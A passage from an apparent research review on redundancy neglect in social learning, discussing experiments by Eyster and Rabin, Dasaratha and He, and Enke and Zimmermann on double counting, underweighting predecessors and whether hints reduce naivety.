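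This is consistent with the findings of Eyster and colleagues, whose students also mostly avoided double counting when they moved one at a time. The evidence for redundancy neglect therefore comes mainly from settings where information overlaps in more complicated ways.

*Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment with college students, found that people can avoid double counting in ordinary conversation. Information travelled at most two steps from its source and became less reliable on the way. Once the analysis allowed for this, the data best fitted a model in which people keep track of where each piece of information came from. Students who talk to one another can say who told them something, unlike participants who see only guesses. Information that travels only two steps also has fewer chances to reach someone by several routes.

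### Whether one error can cancel the other

People can make both errors at once, by giving each predecessor too little weight while ignoring the overlap between predecessors. To see whether the errors cancel, suppose that every agent in Eyster and Rabin's line gives her own signal full weight and each predecessor's log-odds half weight. If all signals are equally strong and favour the same state, the agents' log-odds, in units of one signal, are:

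| Agent | Correct | Half weight on predecessors | Full weight on predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 38 | 512 |

With half weights, the first few agents are underconfident, the fifth is almost exactly as confident as she should be, and later ones are overconfident. Even the fifth agent's belief is distorted, because she counts the first signal 1.7 times and the fourth only 0.5 times. Underweighting predecessors and double counting can therefore cancel out in one agent's confidence, but they would continue to cancel for later agents only if people gave each predecessor less weight as the number of predecessors grew.

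Discounting others' guesses still reduces the harm, just as weaker links do. Participants in Dasaratha and He's main experiment went against their own signals only 37% as often as fully naive agents would have. Sparse groups also overtook dense ones later than the naive model predicts, as we would expect if people discount others' guesses. But the discount did not remove the disadvantage of dense links.

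### Whether pointing out the overlap helps

In Enke and Zimmermann's task, people could do the arithmetic but often did not notice that they needed to. Several versions of the task with overlapping reports, each with 46 or 47 participants, made the need easier to notice.

| Change to the task | Median naivety |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
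| Advice to work out the average of the computers' own signals | 0.00 |
| Overlapping and independent reports in alternation | 0.02 |
| A simpler set of reports | 0.00 |

The hint contained no new information and did not explain how to solve the problem. It reduced average naivety from 0.62 to about 0.25. The explicit advice reduced the average to about 0.33. The median fell to zero, but the average stayed higher because a minority of participants still gave answers that were far off.

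Telling people about the overlap is therefore not enough, since the original instructions had already described it fully. Directing their attention to it while they worked on the answer helped, much as a reminder helped speakers in Graeber and colleagues' study convey how reliable a forecast was.

Such a hint may help people less if they cannot see how the reports are connected. Enke and Zimmermann's participants had a diagram of every link and needed only simple arithmetic. Dasaratha and He's participants knew just the probability of a link, so they could not have worked out exactly which guesses shared information.

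Advice that assumes too much overlap can also cause the opposite error, as it did for some of the language models that Shao and colleagues told to count each source once. Asking people to think about how each report came about does not assume this, but Enke and Zimmermann tested their hint only on reports that did overlap.
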